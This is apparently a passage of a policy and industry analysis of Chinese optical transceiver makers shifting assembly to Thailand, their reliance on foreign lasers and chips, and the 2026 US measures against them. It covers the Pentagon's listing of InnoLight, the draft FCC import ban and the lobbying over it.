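Eoptolink is the company most likely to have actually moved production. Its revenue rose 187% in 2025. If capacity grew at the same rate, and if Citi's 88.4% figure measures capacity, the Chinese plants would have had only a third as much capacity in 2025 as the whole company had in 2024. Production in China would then have shrunk, unless Thailand already held two-thirds of the total in 2024. Both assumptions are shaky, however. Some of the revenue growth came from more expensive modules, which take up no more factory space than cheap ones.

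### Lasers, signal processors and parts from China

Moving assembly to Thailand does little to change where a module's most valuable parts come from. According to Zhongji InnoLight, optical and electrical chips usually account for more than half the material cost of a fast module, and passive optical parts for another 10% to 20%. The company says the suppliers of electrical chips for 200G and above are mainly outside China.

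The most important electrical chip is the digital signal processor (DSP), which plants in Thailand need as much as plants in Suzhou do. Most DSPs for fast modules come from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, which have them made in Taiwan.

Lasers are the tighter constraint in 2026. The fastest common type, the 200-gigabit EML (a laser with a built-in modulator), comes mainly from Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom in the United States and from Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric in Japan. By July 2026, TFC's laser assemblies in Thailand had passed certification and the company had the space to make them, but it produced only small numbers because it couldn't get enough 200-gigabit EMLs.

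Chinese companies are trying to fill this gap. Source Photonics already mass-produces EMLs, and part of its $1.2 billion expansion is for high-end optical chips. Ligent makes its own simpler types of laser but was still developing 100- and 200-gigabit EMLs in 2026.

China is much stronger in the steady lasers that silicon photonics uses. One Chinese laser maker ranked second in the world in 2025 by revenue from selling these chips to other companies. A module maker that shifts to silicon photonics can therefore replace many of its American and Japanese lasers with Chinese ones. It still needs an imported DSP, unless it adopts one of the "linear" designs that don't use one.

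Both kinds of laser start as indium phosphide wafers, and Chinese suppliers are expanding production of these too. One producer is adding capacity for 300,000 wafers a year, for a total of 450,000, and two others have begun new projects, LEDinside reported in August 2026. The largest expansion will mainly serve cheaper transceivers and ordinary telecom parts, so it may not ease the shortage of the fastest lasers. Some American and Japanese laser makers, in turn, depend on Chinese wafers. China has required a government license to export indium phosphide since February 2025, which gives Beijing some leverage over these companies.

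Many of the cheaper parts still come from China. TFC is a major supplier of passive parts and optical engines, and it makes almost all of them in China if Citi's estimate is roughly right. Modules assembled in Thailand very probably contain many Chinese-made parts. Some companies also keep part of the assembly in China, as Accelink did with the optics of its 800G module. InnoLight said in 2025 that it could make modules entirely in Thailand, but a factory that does all of the assembly can still import every component.

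### American rivals in the same region

American module makers have plants in the same countries, and one of the largest plants, Lumentum's, is close to InnoLight's. Lumentum employs more than 12,000 Thai workers in Pathum Thani, just north of Bangkok. The Thai news site springnews (2026) reported that the BOI took journalists through the factory in November 2026. Since 2017 the board has approved seven Lumentum projects there, worth a total of 20.5 billion baht.

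The factory began with parts for telecom networks and now also makes transceivers and tunable lasers. Its latest project, worth 2.3 billion baht, is for high-power lasers, which Lumentum will sell for data centers, medical equipment and the laser sensors in cars. The product is a "chip on submount", a laser fixed to a small base that carries away heat, so the work is probably closer to packaging finished chips than to making them from wafers. Thai officials nonetheless describe the project as making laser chips in Thailand. Lumentum also plans a research and design center in the country.

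Lumentum exported 23 billion baht of goods from Thailand in the year to June 2026. InnoLight, which had about as many Thai workers in July, forecast exports of roughly 240 billion baht for the calendar year. Differences in their products could explain part of this surprisingly wide gap, since a finished 800G module contains hundreds of dollars' worth of parts that other companies made, while a mounted laser is a single component. The two companies may also value their exports differently. Still, the gap is a reason to treat InnoLight's forecast as a target until trade or company accounts confirm it.

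Together, the InnoLight and Lumentum projects are worth 56 billion baht. Between 2021 and September 2026, companies applied to the BOI for incentives on 80 photonics projects worth a total of 83 billion baht. The two totals don't cover exactly the same period, because some of Lumentum's approvals date from before 2021, but these two companies account for much of the Thai industry.

Coherent, the other large American maker, has a long-established plant in Ipoh, Malaysia. According to TrendForce, both American companies used to rely mainly on their own factories but now outsource more of their module production to contractors with plants in Southeast Asia. Many of those contractors are Taiwanese. An American cloud company that replaced InnoLight with Coherent or Lumentum would therefore often still receive modules from Thailand or Malaysia. The new supplier would also compete with InnoLight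 for engineers and trained workers, in a country where InnoLight alone wanted to hire 8,000 more people in five months.

### Early production in California

InnoLight has also started a small project in the United States with Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that makes chips to other firms' designs. They are working on near-package optics, which replace the plug-in module with optical parts placed on the circuit board beside the main chip. Their first joint product has entered early production at Tower's plant in California, according to DIGITIMES's *Innolight starts US NPO pilot production with Tower for AI optical interconnects* (2026).

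Tower's part is probably the silicon photonics chip, since chipmaking is its business. That chip still needs lasers, fibers and assembly, and InnoLight could do this work in Thailand or China. Early production volumes are also small. The project matters more for later years. If cloud companies adopt near-package optics widely, they will need fewer of the plug-in modules that InnoLight's Thai plants make, and InnoLight will already have an American source for a central part of the replacement.

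## US security measures against Chinese transceivers in 2026

Tariffs depend on where a factory is, but US security officials also consider who owns it. In June 2026 the Pentagon put InnoLight on a list of Chinese military companies. By August the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was drafting an import ban that might cover products from the plants in Thailand.

### The Pentagon's list

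The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies it identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the US. In October 2025 the Pentagon's deputy head, Stephen Feinberg, recommended to Congress that eight companies be added, including InnoLight and Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). The Pentagon announced a new list on February 13, 2026, but then withdrew it, according to DLA Piper (2026). The final version, which the Pentagon filed on June 8 and the Federal Register published on June 10, includes InnoLight but not Eoptolink.

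The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists InnoLight on the grounds that the commission in charge of China's state-owned companies indirectly owns part or all of it, and that it is directly affiliated with the industry ministry. The Pentagon did not find that InnoLight contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, a finding it made for many other companies, including the drone maker DJI. InnoLight's entry doesn't mention transceivers, so the listing isn't evidence that the modules are unsafe. InnoLight rejected the designation, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026), and it can ask the Pentagon to reconsider.

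Listing by the Pentagon imposes no immediate sanctions and does not restrict private investment, according to B2B News' *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026). TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) gives June 30, 2026 as the date when a separate provision, Section 805, began barring the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies. Limits on buying those companies' products through other suppliers take effect in June 2027.

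American cloud companies can still buy InnoLight modules for their commercial data centers. The 2027 limits may matter more than the current ones, because some of InnoLight's cloud customers sell services to the military.

### The draft ban and the September rule

The FCC's stronger tool is its Covered List. Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and new models of equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC can add equipment only after another part of the executive branch makes a national security determination, as Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains.

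Reuters first reported the draft ban on August 4, in a story Gulf Times published as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Four people familiar with the plan said the FCC wanted to bar imports of new Chinese transceiver models and hoped to publish the measure before the end of the year, but could still change or shelve it.

InnoLight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day, and Eoptolink's fell too, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. Li (2026) put the sell-off at US$19.1 billion in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*. TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026) includes the companies' replies. InnoLight said the FCC had issued no such document. Eoptolink said it couldn't verify the report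 and was monitoring the situation, and TFC Optical was assessing the possible impact.

A different FCC rule reassured investors in September. The Covered List had long kept out finished products from listed companies, but other manufacturers could still use those companies' parts. On July 22 the FCC voted to close this "component part loophole" by denying authorization to any new device that contains a "logic-bearing" component (roughly, a part that processes data or runs code) from a listed company. The final text, published on September 11, did not target transceivers, 권 reported. 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* noted that InnoLight, Eoptolink, Dongshan Precision and TFC were not among the restricted companies.

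The relief was premature, because the rule's publication did not mean officials had dropped the draft ban. The FCC had adopted the rule almost two weeks before news of the draft ban came out, and the rule dealt with a different problem.

The FCC rule took effect on October 13. 中财网's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026) warns that the chips inside modules could in theory fall under it. This probably matters little for now, because a chip causes a problem only if its maker is on the Covered List, and most of the signal processors are American. The rule would matter much more if the FCC later listed InnoLight itself, because new switches with built-in InnoLight optics might then also be denied authorization. TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007 treats the approval of switches and other finished equipment as a bigger issue than the modules alone.

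In September, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The bill would not restrict what Amazon or Google buys for its own use. Depending on how "Chinese-made" is defined, it might also not cover modules that Chinese companies make in Thailand.

### The lobbying

On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked the FCC not to add transceivers to its list. Within weeks of the first report, Microsoft and a few other companies had also met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council. The meetings became public only in November, in a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews published as *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026).

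A week later, Reuters reported that the administration planned to go ahead anyway. The companies that had objected included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the AI cloud provider CoreWeave and the network equipment maker Cisco, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The ban could still be shelved. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports that the FCC has issued it.

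Cignal AI had predicted in August that the ban would not last. The administration had exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, and the Commerce Department had shelved a restriction on Chinese data-center equipment after a trade truce in October 2025. The November report weakens that prediction, but the administration could shelve this ban too if trade talks with Beijing required it.

### What a transceiver could do

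The administration says it fears that Chinese companies could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure from the start of the data center buildout.

The security concern has some basis because a transceiver module carries all the traffic on its link and runs firmware, which controls the laser and reports temperature and signal quality to the switch. Whoever writes the firmware and chooses the chips has some influence over a device inside the data center.

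Cignal AI considers the danger negligible. The switch a transceiver plugs into controls it and is generally not Chinese, and the transceiver has no outside management connection of its own. The transceiver also can't store or analyze data arriving at hundreds of gigabits per second. Hyperscalers often require MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic on each link. The sending equipment encrypts the data before it reaches the transceiver, so the transceiver could reveal little beyond how much traffic is flowing and between which devices.

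These points address fears of data theft better than fears of disruption, because encryption can't keep a link working if the module fails. Data center networks have spare paths, so the failure of one module is routine. A fault across thousands of modules of the same model would be much more serious, whether deliberate or accidental.

Buyers can reduce this risk by testing modules before approving them, checking that the firmware matches the approved version, and controlling later updates. Tests mostly catch faults that engineers know to look for, so they can't rule out a hidden function in a chip. But most of the chips that handle the data are American designs, so a Chinese manufacturer has less control over a module than it would over a router.

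There appears to be no publicly documented case of a manufacturer tampering with a data-center transceiver. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes the US government for offering no evidence of a threat. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the FCC had not publicly addressed the issue by November. Security consultants outside the government disagree about how serious the risk is, according to Schuman's *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (2026).

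The stronger argument for a ban is about supply. Beijing could slow American data centers by restricting exports of modules or their parts, without tampering with anything. Officials also want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment US carriers had installed before the government acted. Cignal AI rejects the comparison, partly because it estimates that US networks only ever held about $150 million of Huawei equipment. The US depends far more on Chinese transceivers than it ever did on Huawei, but that difference also supports the officials' worry.

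The Republican-chaired House Select Committee on China combines the ownership and security arguments. It said that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centers" and urged the FCC to keep new China-linked transceivers out.

### What a ban would cost

Opponents of the ban mostly argue that nobody else can make enough modules. InnoLight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, another Chinese maker, held 51% of the market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI. Without them, the remaining suppliers would have to roughly double their combined output to keep total supply the same. Applied Optoelectronics, one of the American alternatives, had $81 million of data-center component revenue that quarter, about 3% of InnoLight's.

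Estimates of how long it would take to replace Chinese transceivers vary widely. Counterpoint Research doubts that Western suppliers could absorb InnoLight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, and expects higher prices and delays of several quarters for new AI clusters. Cignal AI says the contract manufacturer Fabrinet would need years. AsiaOne reports that companies told officials they could need up to a decade, but these companies are buyers who want to stop the ban, so their estimate deserves the most caution.

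A report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also found that Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese suppliers. The foundation considers dependence on Chinese suppliers a strategic weakness, so it has little reason to understate what American companies can do.

Cignal AI expects module assembly and testing to be harder to expand than laser production, even though a laser shortage is limiting output in 2026. If InnoLight lost American orders, it would need fewer American and Japanese lasers, and its rivals could buy the lasers it no longer needed. Those rivals would still need trained workers, production lines and customers' approval.

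John Miller of ITI said a ban could nearly halt the data center rollout and leave AI chips that companies have already bought sitting unused for lack of transceivers. That seems too strong for a ban on new models alone, since buyers could keep ordering existing ones. But Cignal AI expects revised and cheaper versions of 800G and 1.6T modules to count as new. Makers revise their designs often, so under that definition the ban would soon affect ordinary purchases.

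China could also retaliate. The companies lobbying against the ban warned that Beijing might cut off exports of indium phosphide, which already require a license. This would hurt Lumentum, Coherent and other laser makers as they tried to expand. Cignal AI adds that Chinese controls on rare earths could block supplies of optical isolators, small parts that keep reflected light out of a laser. After news of the draft broke, the Chinese embassy in Washington promised "all necessary measures" in response to any action that caused material harm.

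### Why 3.2T

Officials are considering a narrower ban that would apply only to 3.2T modules. Morgan Stanley described the idea to clients in October, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed this in November. Production of these modules will probably not ramp up until 2028, with widespread installation in 2029.

A ban starting with 3.2T modules would have almost no effect on sales in 2027. The 800G and 1.6T modules that InnoLight and Eoptolink make in Thailand, including revised versions, could keep entering the US. American suppliers would have one to three years to add capacity, and they would only have to meet demand for the new generation, not replace everything the Chinese companies sell. The delay might also make retaliation less likely.

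The 3.2T threshold fits the supply argument better than the fear of spying. A 1.6T module has the same access to a network as a 3.2T one, and the ban would still let buyers install millions more 1.6T modules. It also would not cover the 2.4T module that InnoLight is working on with Google. Officials would have to decide how to measure near-package and co-packaged optics, which may not come as separate modules.

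### Three ways to write the rule

A "Chinese transceiver" could mean one made in China or one made by a Chinese company. The FCC could also avoid choosing between these definitions by listing all foreign-made transceivers, as it has done with other products. The table shows which new models each option would cover.

| Basis of the rule | Thai-made InnoLight module | Thai-made Eoptolink module | Thai-made Lumentum module | FCC precedent |
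|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | No, if it counts as Thai | No, if it counts as Thai | No | None among the recent listings |
| Named companies | Yes, if the FCC names InnoLight | Yes, if the FCC names Eoptolink | No | Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision |
| All foreign production | Yes, unless it gets an exemption | Yes, unless it gets an exemption | Yes, unless it gets an exemption | Drones, consumer routers |

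A rule based on country of origin would hurt the Chinese companies least. If the FCC adopted the customs test, a module whose main circuit board was assembled in Thailand would probably avoid the restrictions, and makers could move more assembly there to qualify. Such a rule would not address the security problem as officials describe it, because InnoLight can load the same firmware in Saraburi as in Suzhou. The FCC could write a stricter test that considers where the module was designed. InnoLight does little of its research in Thailand, so many of its Thai-made modules might then count as Chinese.

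A rule that names companies would cover their products wherever they are made, and Cignal AI interprets the first Reuters report as suggesting this kind of rule. InnoLight is the obvious candidate because it is on the Pentagon's list, but that doesn't put it on the FCC's list. Eoptolink could keep selling unless officials named it separately.

Companies could try to avoid a rule that names specific companies by changing who owns or sells the product. Counterpoint expects restructuring and joint ventures if the FCC looks at the parent company. TFC already has a 35% stake in a Singapore venture with the Nasdaq-listed company SuperX, which 华尔街见闻 describes as a way around FCC limits on mainland companies. Whether the venture would work depends on how much Chinese ownership the FCC allows. In August, the FCC also proposed rules on companies that put their own name on equipment certified by someone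 else, which could make it harder to sell InnoLight's modules under an American brand.

Recent precedents point to the broadest rule. The FCC listed essentially all foreign-produced drones in December 2025 and consumer routers in March 2026, though models already authorized could stay on sale. On paper, these listings apply to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that many in the industry see them as aimed at China. Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver listing to follow the same pattern and to cover American designs assembled abroad. Such a listing would affect the Southeast Asian plants of Lumentum, Coherent and Fabrinet, which are among the main alternatives to Chinese supply.

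The effect of such a rule would depend on its exemptions. Foreign-made drones and routers can still enter the market with a Conditional Approval from the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and the FCC has announced approvals for routers almost monthly since April. Router applicants must submit a plan and timetable for making their products in the US, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

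Lumentum and Coherent could probably offer a convincing plan. InnoLight could point to its early production in California, but it might have to seek approval from the same department that lists it as a Chinese military company. If officials exempted American companies but not Chinese ones, a rule based on factory location would in effect depend on ownership.
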